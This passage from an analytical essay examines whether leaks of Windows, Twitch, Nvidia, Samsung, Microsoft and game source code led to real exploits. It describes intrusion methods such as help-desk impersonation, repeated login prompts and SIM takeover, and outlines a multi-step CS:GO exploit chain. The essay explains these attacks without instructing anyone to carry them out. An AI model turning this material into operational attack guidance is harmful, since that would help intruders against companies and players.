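| 2023 | Network login | A shortcut meant for local use that outsiders could also request |
| 2025 | File system | A length read from the disk without a check |

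The 2006 flaw is the most striking. An attacker could reach it with a single network message, before giving any password. A developer's comment in the source, dated 1998, recorded the removal of the check that would have prevented the flaw. Anyone who downloaded the leaked code in February 2004 could read that comment, yet Microsoft did not patch the flaw until December 2006. Somebody may have found it and used it quietly in the meantime, or, with 30,000 files to read, nobody may have looked closely at that part of the code.

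Attackers exploited the 2025 flaw before Microsoft had a patch, and CISA added it to the KEV catalogue. The faulty code had been public for 21 years by then. Nothing indicates that the attackers found the flaw in the leaked code, and they could also have found it in the binary, which every Windows user has. Twinkle credits human researchers with finding all four flaws. One of them, Mateusz Jurczyk, found the 2013 flaw by running the binary under a tool he had helped write. The leaked source would have helped less in that case, because it lacked a file that defined one of the data structures involved.

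One weakness of the exercise, which Twinkle acknowledges, is that the agent could compare its findings with answers that readers in 2004 did not have. Even so, the source alone did not clearly show which suspicious lines were dangerous. Analysis of it gave only six out of ten confidence for three of the four matches and underestimated the severity of the file system flaw.

Seven of the eleven confirmed findings matched no published flaw. Twinkle withheld their details in case some still exist in current Windows, and nobody has announced whether they do.

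Twinkle's post also describes a case in which leaked Windows source did lead to new discoveries. In 2016 a researcher known as R00tkitSMM found two flaws by reading the Windows Research Kernel, a leaked copy of the Windows core from around the time of Server 2003, and reported them to Microsoft, which patched both. One of them, CVE-2016-0040, let an attacker already on a machine take full control of it. CISA added it to the KEV catalogue on 28 March 2022, according to EIP's *CVE-2016-0040*.

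This is a second link between leaked Windows source and real attacks, though it is weaker than the one for the bitmap flaw. The account of how R00tkitSMM found the flaws is second-hand. The KEV entry shows that attackers used CVE-2016-0040 at some point, but not whether they did so before the patch. Public exploits for the flaw are available, so the attackers may have copied one and used it on machines that had not been updated. In that case, a leak helped a researcher find a flaw, and the attacks came after Microsoft had fixed it.

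### The 2020 leak

A smaller leak came in June 2017, when Microsoft confirmed that part of the source code for Windows 10, then its current system, had appeared online. *Windows 10 Source Code Leaked* (Morris, 2017) describes a dispute about the leak's size. The Register called it a massive trove, with code for USB and Wi-Fi as well as unreleased versions of Windows. The Verge called it relatively minor because much of the material was already circulating among Microsoft's partners and customers. The website that hosted the files took them down. The case is a weak test of what happens when current code leaks, because the amount of new material was small and uncertain.

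On 24 September 2020 someone using the name billgates3 posted a much larger collection, 43 gigabytes in all, on the message board 4chan as a torrent, a format for sharing big files between many computers. *Developer successfully compiled leaked source code for MS Windows XP* (Paganini, 2020) listed source code for Windows Server 2003, Windows 2000, two versions of NT, several versions of Windows for small devices and two of MS-DOS. The main attraction was Windows XP, which Microsoft had released 19 years earlier.

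The total exaggerates the amount of code. According to The Hacker News, the torrent also contained videos about conspiracy theories involving Bill Gates and material from earlier leaks, including the Windows 10 components from 2017. Sophos, a British security company, took the sizes of some archives from a screenshot that it advised readers to treat with caution. By those figures, the archive covering XP and Server 2003 was about 2.4 gigabytes, roughly nineteen times the size of the Windows 2000 archive in the same collection.

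Microsoft did not immediately say whether the code was real, but a developer known as NTDEV soon showed that it was by compiling it. Paganini reported that NTDEV built Server 2003 without trouble and also compiled XP, although the XP source lacked some critical files, including the one for winlogon, the program that handles logging in. The 2004 code had been too fragmentary to compile. Code that compiles is more useful to an attacker, who can alter it, run it and watch what each part does.

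### What people expected, and what happened

By 2020 only about 1% of the world's computers ran XP (over 1% according to The Hacker News, 0.82% according to Trend Micro's *Windows XP Source Code Leaked… So What?*). But Trend Micro gave a rough estimate, based on conversations with people in the industry, that about a quarter of cash machines still used it, which could mean more than 750,000 machines.

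Hospitals were another concern. *Windows XP, Server 2003 Source Code Leak Leaves IoT, OT Devices Vulnerable*, by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, draws on a study of 1.2 million connected devices in the United States. XP ran on 11% of the medical imaging devices, and XP or Server 2003 ran on 21% of the X-ray machines. Such machines are hard to update because hospitals have to take them out of service and check that their specialised software still works. Unit 42 predicted that the leak would let more hackers find flaws for which no fix existed, and wrote of "infinite possibilities" for attackers. The article also recommended Palo Alto's products.

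Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, Trend Micro's programme for buying vulnerabilities from researchers, thought exploit developers were probably already searching the leaked code for bugs that would work on current systems. But he said that a bug in XP does not translate directly into an attack on a modern system, because newer versions of Windows have extra defences. Sophos thought the leak was more likely to prompt nostalgia than to cause a security disaster.

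So far, Sophos's guess looks the best of these. Nobody appears to have credited the 2020 code as the source of a published vulnerability, and investigators don't seem to have traced any reported attack on XP machines to it. Twinkle's post discusses flaws that people found by reading leaked Windows source and mentions none from this leak, though it was not meant to be a complete survey. The KEV catalogue can't settle the matter because it records that attackers have used a flaw, not how they found it.

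The contrast with 2004 also depends partly on gta's behaviour. People know the bitmap flaw came from the leak because gta boasted about it and named the file. If gta had quietly sold the flaw, Kaspersky would have seen an image that infected computers and might never have connected it with the leak. Anyone who found a flaw in the XP code had good legal reasons not to say how they found it.

### Why the two leaks turned out differently

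| | February 2004 | September 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Fragments of Windows 2000 and NT 4.0 | Most of XP and Server 2003, plus older systems |
| Age of the main code | 3½ years | About 17 to 19 years |
| People still using it | 17% to over 25% of web users had Internet Explorer 5 | About 1% of computers ran XP |
| Vendor support | Still available for some affected versions | Ended in 2014 for XP and 2015 for Server 2003 |
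| New flaws publicly traced to the leak | One named, others alleged | None known |
| Attacks traced to the leak | Yes, reported from May 2004 | None known |

Age is the most obvious difference. Anderson's model implies that XP should have had fewer easy flaws left by 2020, but testers had not found everything worth finding. Microsoft patched two of Twinkle's four matches in 2023 and 2025. According to Twinkle, the file system flaw had survived in every release of Windows since 2000, so the XP and Server 2003 code that anyone could download in September 2020 presumably contained it too. The flaw was serious, and it also affected Windows 10 machines that were fully updated at the time. The remaining flaws may well have been harder to recognise.

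Several commentators thought that XP had too few users to interest attackers. Tom's Hardware's *Windows XP Source Code Leaked, Posted to 4chan (Update, It Works)* argued that hackers were unlikely to invest time in new exploits for so little money. This is reasonable, but Agent was also aimed at a small group: people who used the Russian version of Windows 2000 with an old browser. Its author could start from gta's working example, so the attack took less work. Having few targets may deter attackers from looking for a new flaw, but not from using one that somebody else has published.

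XP's small number of users also can't explain why nobody used the leaked code to attack newer systems. The Hacker News pointed out that Windows 10 might share flaws with XP, in which case the leak threatened far more people. The lack of attacks on newer systems would then have to mean that the shared flaws were hard to find, hard to exploit or already known to the people who wanted them.

They were certainly harder to exploit. The bitmap flaw overwrote the stack, the part of memory where a program keeps temporary data and return addresses. Sophos recalled that before the last service pack for XP, almost any flaw of this kind in a popular Windows program could be turned into a working attack. Later versions of Windows made such attacks much harder. Data execution prevention stops the processor from running instructions that an attacker has placed in memory reserved for data. Address space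 layout randomisation moves programs to unpredictable places in memory, so the attacker doesn't know where to jump. On a current system, a mistake like the one in imgbmp.cxx would more likely crash the browser than give an attacker control of the computer.

These defences make attacks harder but don't prevent every one. Attackers exploited the 2025 file system flaw on modern Windows. The 2023 login flaw was a design mistake, so memory protections didn't apply to it. Childs was right that newer defences would reduce the damage, but they can't account for all of the difference.

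Attackers had little need to find new flaws in XP itself. Unit 42 counted 741 published vulnerabilities in XP, 325 of which could let an attacker run code. Microsoft had stopped issuing fixes in 2014, with rare exceptions such as the 2017 patch against the WannaCry worm. The Hacker News concluded that the leak hardly made XP a bigger target.

Attackers had plenty of known exploits in 2004 too, but a flaw without a patch was more useful to them then than in 2020. In 2004 Microsoft was regularly repairing Windows 2000 and its browser, and an attacker with the bitmap flaw could reach people who had installed every available patch for Internet Explorer 5. By 2020 almost any flaw that had come to light since 2014 offered the same advantage on XP, so one more added very little. This seems to be the best explanation for the lack of new attacks on XP machines, although it doesn't cover Windows 10.

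The last possibility is that the people most able to use the XP code already had it. The leaker claimed that hackers had passed many of the files around privately for years. Sophos had heard similar rumours and thought it unlikely that one person had suddenly taken everything from a single store inside Microsoft. A reader named John Turner commented on the Sophos article that he had belonged to a group that analysed Windows source "back in the XP days" and had found many bugs, including some in the kernel. His comment is unverified, but some of the files had certainly circulated earlier, since the torrent included code from the 2004 and 2017 leaks. Governments also had licensed access to Windows source. If private readers had already found the easy flaws in XP, their attacks would have come before September 2020, and the public leak would seem harmless.

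Before the 2004 leak, too, Mainsoft and other licensees had held the Windows 2000 code for years, yet gta still found the bitmap flaw in it. Microsoft had already found the flaw but fixed it only in the newer browser. Private readers had evidently not exhausted the exploitable flaws in that code, but nobody knows how many people had privately read either that code or XP's.

The evidence therefore rules out only the idea that the old code had no serious flaws left. It somewhat supports the view that new flaws found only in XP were worth little to attackers, and that modern defences made flaws shared with newer versions of Windows harder to exploit. It can't show how much each of these mattered, or whether the code's earlier private circulation mattered more, because the two leaks differed in nearly all these respects. A better test would be a leak of current code, from products with many users,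 that few outsiders had seen before.

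## What followed the Lapsus$ thefts and the Twitch leak

The code in the big Windows leaks was three to nineteen years old, and outsiders had already read some of it. Between October 2021 and March 2022, four leaks exposed newer code from companies with many millions of users. An anonymous intruder published code from the streaming site Twitch, and the extortion group Lapsus$ stole and published code from Nvidia, Samsung and Microsoft.

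### Twitch's code and its payment records

On 6 October 2021 someone posted a 125-gigabyte torrent of Twitch's internal files on 4chan. The poster claimed it held almost 6,000 code repositories, including every change to the site's code since its early days. A reporter for The Record checked parts of the files. According to the reporter's article, *Twitch source code and business data leaked on 4chan* (2021), the most sensitive folders covered how Twitch identifies users and logs them in, its administrators' tools, and the security team's threat models. The threat models contained design knowledge that an attacker could use unusually directly. The torrent also held records of what Twitch had paid its streamers since 2019.

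Twitch (2021) blamed an error in a server configuration change, which had let an outsider reach the data. It said passwords, full card numbers and bank details had not leaked, and that the effect on customers was minimal. As a precaution, it reset every stream key, the code a streamer's software uses to send video to the right channel. Twitch did this centrally within about a day, although some streamers had to copy the new key into their software by hand.

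Outside experts expected worse. Platformer's *A catastrophe at Twitch* quoted former Twitch engineers who described a notoriously lax approach to internal security, which suggests that the code had exploitable flaws. In CyberScoop's *Trolls defaced Twitch’s website with pictures of Jeff Bezos*, Sergey Shcherbel of Kaspersky warned that leaked code and information about a company's infrastructure make other vulnerabilities easier to find.

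The defacement in that headline is the best candidate for an attack that used the code. Two days after the leak, someone replaced the background images on several of Twitch's game pages with a picture of Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, which owns Twitch. The pictures disappeared within a few hours. Futurism said it was unclear whether the prank was connected to the leak, but noted that the same picture had appeared in a 4chan post supposedly written by the leaker. If the leaker was responsible, they may have used access left over from the original break-in, and the prank would not be evidence of what a stranger could do with the published code.

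The effects of the payment records are much easier to trace. CyberScoop reported that some streamers feared people would use the figures to harass them. PC Gamer's *Twitch streamers aren't particularly bothered about their pay leaking* reported that many others hardly cared, and that the information was already fairly easy to obtain. According to Fortune (2021), the figures mainly covered subscriptions and advertising, and left out sponsorship, merchandise and donations made through Twitch.

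The most serious documented consequence came in Turkey. In *Turkey's Twitch scandal explained*, İdil describes how streamers there went through the records and noticed that channels with only 40 or 50 viewers were making unusually large sums. Ahmet Sonuç, a popular streamer who investigated, said that some made up to $2,500 a day. Criminals had been using stolen credit cards to buy Bits, the tokens viewers give to streamers. The streamers who received them cashed them in, kept a share and sent the rest back to the criminals.

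In January 2022, Tubefilter's *Forty Arrested In Turkey For Alleged $10 Million Money-Laundering Scheme On Twitch* reported arrests in eleven provinces and put the alleged proceeds at $9.8 million. *Luxury on the Surface*, from the British security think tank RUSI, counts 31 Twitch influencers among the suspects. The scheme had been running for about two years before the leak helped to expose it, though nobody needed the source code to spot it.

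### How Lapsus$ got in

The fullest account of Lapsus$ is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023). The Board, a US panel of government and industry experts, consulted nearly 40 organisations and individuals. It found that Lapsus$ had eight to ten known members in April 2022, mainly in Britain and Brazil, some of them teenagers.

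Lapsus$ and the similar groups that the Board studied relied chiefly on stolen logins and deceived staff. They bought passwords from criminal dealers, phoned help desks while posing as employees, and sent people repeated login requests until someone approved one. They also took over victims' phone numbers to receive one-time login codes, and Lapsus$ offered phone company insiders up to $20,000 a week to help with this. Some of the groups also exploited software flaws, but researchers saw no zero-days, only well-known flaws that already had patches.

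Once inside, the intruders searched for more credentials. Microsoft had described Lapsus$ searching code repositories and chat channels for them, and the Board adds examples, including administrators' passwords in a spreadsheet and cloud access keys in Slack messages. Robert Joyce, a member of the Board, later called the methods "low-cost, scalable, and repeatable" in *Cyber Safety Review Board's examination of the Lapsus$ attacks* (2023).

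Lapsus$ used stolen source code mainly to look for passwords and to demand ransoms. It could talk its way into well-defended companies, so it had little reason to spend months studying the code for new flaws. But once it had published the code, more patient people could download and study it.

### Nvidia and the mining limiter

Nvidia dated the intrusion to 23 February 2022. It confirmed to Fox Business (*Nvidia employee credentials, company data leaked in cybersecurity incident*) that the intruders had taken employee credentials and proprietary information and had begun to leak them. Lapsus$ claimed to have a terabyte of data, and had released about 20 gigabytes when HotHardware published *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware*. The Board later gave a figure of about 150 gigabytes for an unnamed technology company that is evidently Nvidia.

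According to HotHardware's headline, criminals soon used certificates from the leak to disguise malware. Harm from the leaked code itself is harder to find.

A flaw in a graphics driver, the software that lets an operating system control the graphics card, can give an attacker deep control over a computer. Nvidia regularly announced flaws in its drivers before the leak and continued to announce them afterwards, for instance in October 2023. Its list of security bulletins gives each flaw's identifier, severity and date, which is not enough to tell whether someone found the flaw in the leaked code.

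In 2021, people mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying graphics cards that Nvidia wanted to sell to gamers, because the cards are good at the repetitive calculations mining required. Nvidia began shipping cards with a limiter, called Lite Hash Rate or LHR, that slowed them down when they mined. According to Sims, in *Nvidia attackers threaten to leak mining-limiter bypass algorithm*, Lapsus$ demanded that Nvidia remove the limiter and threatened to publish the algorithm behind it if Nvidia refused. Lapsus$ also offered to sell a way round the limiter. The Board records an asking price of $1 million plus a share of the proceeds. Nobody seems to know whether the group found a buyer.

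About ten weeks after the theft, the mining company NiceHash announced that its software could fully unlock most of the limited cards. The timing looks suspicious until it is set beside what miners had achieved earlier:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2021 | Nvidia accidentally defeats the first version of the limiter by releasing a driver without it |
| August 2021 | Mining software recovers about 70% of full speed on cards with an improved version |
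| 23 February 2022 | Nvidia's date for the intrusion |
| Early May 2022 | NiceHash recovers 100% on most cards, but not on two models with the newest version |
| 19 May 2022 | NiceHash recovers 90% on those two models |

The first and fourth rows come from TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* (2022), and the last from TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022). TechPowerUp credits NiceHash with the August 2021 breakthrough, while Law (2022), in *NiceHash Officially Cracks NVIDIA LHR Limiter On Windows, Linux Platforms*, credits another program, NBMiner. Either way, miners had reached most of the cards' full mining speed without any leaked code.

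NiceHash did not explain how the full unlock worked. Club386's *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock* presumed that it wanted to stop Nvidia from fixing the hole, and called the result seemingly inevitable after months of effort. Someone who had used stolen code would also have kept quiet. The newest version of the limiter took longer to unlock, which counts slightly against a link to the theft. If NiceHash had had the algorithm, it might have defeated every version at once, unless the leaked files did not cover the newest one.

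The leak may therefore have saved miners some time, or it may have made no difference. The limiter was also hard to protect by secrecy. Anyone could buy a card and experiment on it in private, and they lost almost nothing if an attempt failed. Swire expected secrecy to work worst under these conditions. Defeating the limiter harmed Nvidia's plans for who should buy its cards, but it did not let anyone break into a customer's computer.

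### Samsung's phone security code

In early March 2022 Lapsus$ published 190 gigabytes of data from Samsung, including code that protects Galaxy phones. Wccftech's *Samsung Gets Hacked by Same Group That Compromised NVIDIA’s Data* itemised what the group claimed to have:

- Bootloader code for all recent devices. A bootloader starts the phone, and with secure boot it also checks that nobody has tampered with the operating system before letting it run.
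- The code of every "trusted applet" in TrustZone, a walled-off part of the phone's processor. These small programs handle sensitive work such as encryption, and they are meant to stay safe even if an attacker controls the rest of the phone.
- The algorithms for unlocking a phone with a fingerprint or face.
- Code for the servers that activate phones and log people in to their Samsung accounts.
- Confidential code from Qualcomm, which makes chips for some Samsung phones.

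SiliconANGLE's *Source code stolen in Samsung data breach* (2022) reported that Samsung confirmed the theft on 7 March. The company acknowledged only the theft of "some source code relating to the operation of Galaxy devices". It said that the intruders had taken no personal information and that it did not expect any effect on its business or customers, according to Security Systems News' *Samsung announces data breach, source code access for Galaxy devices* (2022). Samsung based this on an "initial analysis" within days of the theft, too early for anyone to know what readers would find in so much code. Security Magazine's *Samsung confirms data breach affecting source code* warned that the leak could affect the phones' security in the long term.

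It is difficult to tell whether the leak helped anyone find a flaw reported in this software after March 2022. Every Galaxy phone contains the bootloader and the trusted applets as binaries, and researchers had been reverse-engineering Samsung's TrustZone software for years before Lapsus$ published the source. Someone could have found such a flaw by studying either the binaries or the leaked source.

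A flaw that researchers reported to Samsung before the theft cannot have come from the leak. For later flaws, the best evidence that the finder didn't use the leaked code is a detailed account of how they worked from the binary. Without one, investigators have to rely on the finder's word, and few people would admit to reading stolen code as openly as gta did.

Outsiders probably learned more from the leak about Samsung's servers than about its phones. They could already study the phone software in binary form, but they had no copy of the server programs that activate phones and check account logins.

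### Microsoft and code that runs only on servers

Lapsus$ posted a screenshot from inside Microsoft's systems on Sunday 20 March 2022, and the next day it released a 9-gigabyte archive of more than 250 projects. Thurrott explained that the archive expanded to about 37 gigabytes when uncompressed, though some reports treated the two sizes as separate releases. The group claimed that the archive contained 90% of the code for the search engine Bing and about 45% of the code for Bing Maps and the voice assistant Cortana. Neowin noted that it was unclear how recent the material was.

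Microsoft traced the theft to a single compromised account and said that it involved no customer code or data. Its security team was already investigating the account when Lapsus$ boasted about the break-in on Telegram. The boast prompted the team to interrupt the theft, which limited what the group could steal.

The Microsoft leak affected only web infrastructure, websites and mobile apps, according to CPO Magazine. Digital Trends reported that it did not include Windows or Office. Apart from the apps, the leaked code is mostly server-side, meaning that it runs on its owner's computers and customers use it over the internet. Customers have their own copies of installed code, such as Windows.

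Suppose the login program from the beginning, which restarts its count of failed attempts when the user reconnects, runs on a company's servers. Once the company learns of the flaw, it corrects the code and puts the new version on its servers. Every visitor then gets the corrected program, whether or not they have heard of the problem. Large services usually introduce a change in stages, but this often takes only hours or days.

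If a program runs on customers' computers, the company has to publish a patch and wait for each customer to install it. People who kept an old version of Internet Explorer, for instance, remained exposed to the bitmap flaw after Microsoft fixed it in the new one. Attackers can also compare the old binary with the patched one, find what changed, and attack anyone who has not yet updated. A company that fixes a program on its own servers doesn't have to give outsiders either version.

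Swire's model still predicts that a leak of server code helps attackers more, since an outsider studying Bing can see only the pages it sends back. A single flaw can also expose every user of a service, since their data is in one place.

A leak of server code should speed up the discovery of flaws more than a leak of installed code does, but each flaw should stay useful to attackers for less time once the owner knows about it. The owner therefore needs to find the flaw before attackers do or notice the attack quickly. It is more likely to notice an attack on its own servers, where it can record every request, than one on a customer's computer.

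Outsiders have less chance of seeing what happened with the Bing and Twitch code. If an attacker had used the Bing code to find a flaw, Microsoft could have repaired it without telling anyone. The KEV catalogue probably wouldn't have recorded it either, because it lists flaws that organisations need to fix, and Microsoft's customers can't fix Bing. The same applies to Twitch. A lack of reported attacks is therefore weaker evidence about Bing and Twitch than about Nvidia's drivers or Samsung's phones, which independent researchers can examine.

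### What the thieves did with stolen code

The Board's chapter on the impact of these groups lists about twenty thefts. Roughly half involved source code from technology, phone and game companies. In some of these, the intruders also took passwords or keys. The list mentions criminals signing malware with stolen certificates, but no attack that relied on a flaw found in the stolen code.

The Board instead describes extortion, in which the groups threatened to publish code, auctioned it or gave it away. Even the extortion may not have earned much. The FBI told the Board that it had no evidence of anyone paying Lapsus$ a ransom and did not know of the group selling stolen data, although other experts said that some victims had paid. A threat to publish works only if the owner believes that publication would do harm, and Nvidia did not give in to the demand over its limiter.

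The Board did not mention any attacks that used the leaked code, which is useful but limited evidence. It mainly investigated how the groups got in and how companies could have stopped them, not what thousands of strangers did with the files they downloaded. Some victims refused to take part. The Board published its findings only 16 months after the Samsung and Microsoft leaks, and some flaws in the leaked Windows code took much longer than that to come to light.

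Nobody can withdraw a torrent once other people have copied it, and an AI agent can now search the leaked code much more cheaply than a human reader could in 2022. Old code for Bing or Twitch becomes less useful as the owners replace the software on their servers. But phones and graphics cards from that period are still in use, and some of the phones no longer receive security updates.

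## Game code leaks and the fear of attacks on players

Multiplayer games are a hard test of what secrecy protects, because the program on each player's computer has to accept data from strangers. A bug in the code that reads this data may let a stranger run a program on the player's machine. Access to the source code should make such bugs easier to find, and a popular game has millions of players to attack.

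Counter-Strike: Global Offensive (CS:GO), a shooting game from the American company Valve, had about 21 million players a month, according to *CS:GO: From Zero to 0-day*, the security company Neodyme's account of attacking it. *Offensive on the Source Engine network protocol part 1* (mrnbayoh, 2025) explains that the game was an attractive target because anyone could run a server for it. A player's copy downloaded and interpreted maps, 3D models and images from the server. It also played other people's voices and displayed a web page specified by the server.

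Much of the code was old. Valve built CS:GO on its 2004 Source engine (the name is unrelated to source code), which reused parts of engines from 1998 and 1996.

### The Counter-Strike leak of April 2020

On 22 April 2020, a torrent containing source code for Valve's CS:GO and Team Fortress 2 spread online. GamesRadar reported in *Valve says no reason for CSGO, Team Fortress 2 source code leak* that people warned players to stay offline and, in some cases, to uninstall the games. Tyson (2020) reported in *Valve says don't be alarmed about the leaked CS:GO source code* that some community servers shut down because their owners feared remote code execution.

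Valve replied within hours, according to PortSwigger's *Developer says gamers needn’t ‘avoid the current builds’*. It believed the files were a limited set of engine code that it had given to partners in late 2017 and that had first leaked in 2018. It saw no reason for players to avoid the current versions, but recommended its official servers "for greatest security". Using official servers made sense whether or not the code had leaked, since the danger came from servers that strangers ran.

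Nobody appears to have confirmed that the leaked code was used to attack a player. Five days after the leak, 0xEmma, BugByte and SebastianP (2020), in *Source Engine CS:GO BuildID*, published an exploit for CS:GO, but nobody seems to have tied it to the leak. The timing is similar to that of gta's bitmap flaw, though gta named the leaked file.

If Valve was right about the code's history, some people had been able to read it for two years before the April leak. The leak mainly gave it to more people, so comparing the months before and after it is less informative.

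### Flaws that Valve already knew about

A year later the fears seemed to have come true. In April 2021 Secret Club, a group of reverse engineers, announced that attackers could take over players' computers through Source engine games, and other researchers described similar flaws. No confirmed victims seem to have come forward. PC Gamer's *Steam Invites and TF2 community servers may have been used to hijack PCs* put the claim no more strongly than its title. The dates on which researchers reported the flaws also count against the leak as their cause:

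| Route of attack | Researcher | Reported to Valve | How they found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam game invitation | Florian, Secret Club | June 2019 | Not explained |
| Malicious server (three separate exploits) | Neodyme | 1 March 2020 | Binary, automated testing and source leaks |
| Malicious server | Bien Pham | About April 2020 | Not known |
| Malicious server | Other Secret Club members | 4 January 2021 | Intercepted traffic and reverse engineering |

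Florian told Valve about the invitation flaw ten months before the April 2020 leak, according to Vice's *Counter Strike bug allows hackers to take over a PC with a Steam invite*. Steam is Valve's games store, and its invitations could carry extra text that a game treated as commands when it started. An attacker could use this text to connect the victim's game to a remote console, a channel meant for people who run servers. The game then accepted compressed files that were supposed to be screenshots, even though it had not requested any. A flaw in the unpacking code, which dated from 2003, let the attacker run a program. Florian estimated that this worked 80% of the time and thought it could spread from friend to friend like a worm.

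Secret Club's technical write-up, *CVE-2021-30481* (2021), includes pieces of game code with what look like the programmers' own variable names. Florian may therefore have had some source code by then, or a binary that still contained its debugging names. Neodyme discovered that Valve had mistakenly shipped such a binary for the Mac in April 2017.

Neodyme reported its flaws seven weeks before the April leak, but its researchers did use leaked source. They spent weeks reading disassembled code alongside earlier leaks, which they called "very helpful", mostly because source is more pleasant to read than compiled code. One of their three exploits combined several mistakes in the game's logic:

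1. When someone plays alone, the game runs a small server on the same computer and trusts it. CS:GO recognised such a server by its limit of one player, so a malicious server could claim the same limit and gain the same trust.
2. The game refused to download dangerous types of file, but it checked the end of the file name before cutting long names to 256 characters. The attacker could add a harmless ending that the game would then cut off.
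3. The trusted server could also make the game overwrite one of its own files. When the game next started, it noticed the damage and fell back to an "insecure" mode, in which it loaded the attacker's program.

The researchers found the first mistake by accident, because their test server set the limit to one. They found the second by analysing download code that had changed little in recent years, which is where an old leak would be most useful.

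Only the last flaw in the table was clearly reported after the leak. Secret Club's *Counter-Strike Global Offsets* (2021) describes how the flaw's finders built a tool to intercept and alter messages between the game and a server. They found message definitions through a web search and worked out the rest from the binary. Their account does not mention leaked source. Pham's flaw is harder to date, because Upcomer's *Reports* quotes only a complaint from April 2021 that Valve had ignored it "for a year".

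The April 2020 leak therefore did not cause most of these discoveries, and no evidence links it to the others. Earlier leaks helped at least one team, but that team reported what it found. Valve put players at greater risk by taking about 22 months to fix the invitation flaw in CS:GO and almost 14 to fix the flaws Neodyme found. During that time, a thief would have gained more from Valve's reports of unfixed bugs than from source code several years old.

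### Searching the leaked code for flaws

*Exploring Counter-Strike* (Cutillas and Jacotot, 2024) describes about 25 days of work on CS:GO in 2021 by two interns at the French security company Synacktiv. They used the leaked 2017 source from public repositories and an up-to-date copy of the game, and came close to directly testing how useful the leaked source was.

The reviewers found 13 flaws in the source that other people had already discovered. They also found two serious ones in the code that handles a player's first contact with a server, but Valve had fixed both in the current binary. They found no interesting new vulnerabilities.

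Their one useful discovery came from fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of altered files to see which ones crash it. Two nights of fuzzing produced around a hundred distinct crashes. One of the bugs that caused them looked exploitable. It was in the code that reads 3D models, and it let a file write data outside its proper place in memory. Fuzzing doesn't necessarily need source code. Rhino Security Labs chose it to look for flaws in another Valve game, Left 4 Dead 2, because the source was not available.

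Cutillas and Jacotot found the source code more useful after they had discovered the flaw. They learned from it how a server could make a player's game load the faulty model, and how to place chosen data in the game's memory. They got as far as crashing the game remotely, and believed that a determined attacker could take control.

This was a small search by two people, and many others had read the code before them. But it suggests that players were safe from the leaked source partly because the code was old. The 2017 code contained recognisable flaws, which anyone who read it before Valve fixed them could have tried to exploit. In 2022 and 2023, mrnbayoh still found several new flaws that allowed remote code execution.

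### Cheating in League of Legends

A cheat runs on the cheater's own computer, so its maker doesn't need a way into anyone else's. Even a small advantage attracts paying customers, and a cheater who gets caught can start again with a new account. An attacker who wants to take over other players' computers needs a rarer kind of flaw, a way to reach victims, and some reason to think the attack is worth the effort. If leaked game code helps anyone, it should therefore help cheat makers first.

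In January 2023 thieves tricked a Riot Games employee by text message and stole the source code of League of Legends, Teamfight Tactics and Packman, the older of Riot's two anti-cheat systems. They said they had been in the network for 36 hours and had wanted the newer system, Vanguard, according to BleepingComputer's *Hackers auction alleged source code for League of Legends*. Riot refused to pay a ransom. The thieves then asked at least $1 million for League and Packman, or $500,000 for Packman alone, according to TechRadar's *League of Legends source code auctioned off by hackers*.

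Riot said that "any exposure of source code can increase the likelihood of new cheats emerging" (quoted in Kerr, 2023). Paul Chamberlain, Riot's former anti-cheat lead, agreed in TechCrunch's *Riot Games hack could help cheaters* that the code would make the game easier for cheat developers to understand. Riot also promised to replace League's anti-cheat system sooner, according to RiftFeed's *League of Legends Dev States They Will Speed Up Anti-Cheat Improvements* (2023).

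Cheat makers had worked without the source code for years. Most League of Legends cheats are scripts, programs that aim, dodge and press buttons faster than a person can. Riot Games' */dev: Removing Cheaters from LoL* explains that script makers disassemble the game to find its important functions.

In June 2018 Riot began to encrypt much of the League of Legends binary, and the measured cheating rate fell to zero. Riot expected cheat makers to need six months to recover, but they took about 85 days, according to */dev: Anti-Cheat in LoL (& More)*, a post by the Riot anti-cheat engineer mirageofpenguins. This is a rare measurement of how long obscurity can delay attackers, although Riot was hiding the contents of a binary that people already had, not source code.

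Riot's later figures show that cheating had risen well before the theft:

| Period | Games affected | What Riot counted |
|---|---|---|
| 14 April 2016 | 4.4%, then a record | Ranked games with a cheater |
| 2019 | Under 0.25% | Ranked games with a cheater |
| Late 2020 to early 2024 | At least 1% | Ranked games with a scripter |
| Early 2024 | Up to 1 in 15 | Games with a scripter or a bot |
| Mid-2024, after Vanguard arrived | 1 in 200 | Ranked games with a scripter |

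The third row follows from a statement in */dev: Vanguard x LoL Retrospective* (mirageofpenguins, 2024) that Vanguard had brought the ranked scripting rate below 1% for the first time in nearly four years. The rate had therefore passed 1% more than two years before the theft. It may have risen faster afterwards, but the figure of 1 in 15 isn't evidence of this, because it includes bots, which are programs that play whole games by themselves. Riot also added new ways of detecting cheats during 2023, which would have raised the count even if cheating had stayed the same.

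In */dev: Vanguard x LoL*, published shortly before Vanguard's release, the Riot engineer mirageofpenguins mainly blamed Packman's age. Packman had protected League for nearly six years, and getting past it had become "closer to a training exercise". The engineer added that the theft had made this only "potentially easier". Riot was trying to persuade players to accept an unpopular new system, so it had reason to stress how weak Packman had become, yet it gave the theft only a small part. The stolen code probably helped some cheat makers, but we can't separate its effect from a rise in cheating that was already under way.

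Anti-cheat teams also rely on a kind of obscurity that a source leak would not necessarily end. Riot delays some bans at random so that cheat makers can't tell what gave them away and, in Swire's terms, learn less from each attempt. Some of Riot's hidden traps work only once, because cheat makers examine every ban and soon discover the traps. Players who are caught can return cheaply, since in 2024 an account ready for ranked play cost about $1.99.

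### Grand Theft Auto V before and after its leak

On 24 December 2023 someone posted links to the source code of Grand Theft Auto V on the messaging service Telegram. Truță (2023), in *GTA 5 Source Code Leaked After September Hack on Rockstar*, traced the leak to the September 2022 intrusion at the game's developer, Rockstar Games. Lawrence Abrams, of the security news site BleepingComputer, thought the code looked genuine but could not verify it. The leaker claimed to have received the code in August 2023 and to have released it to stop scammers who were falsely offering to sell it.

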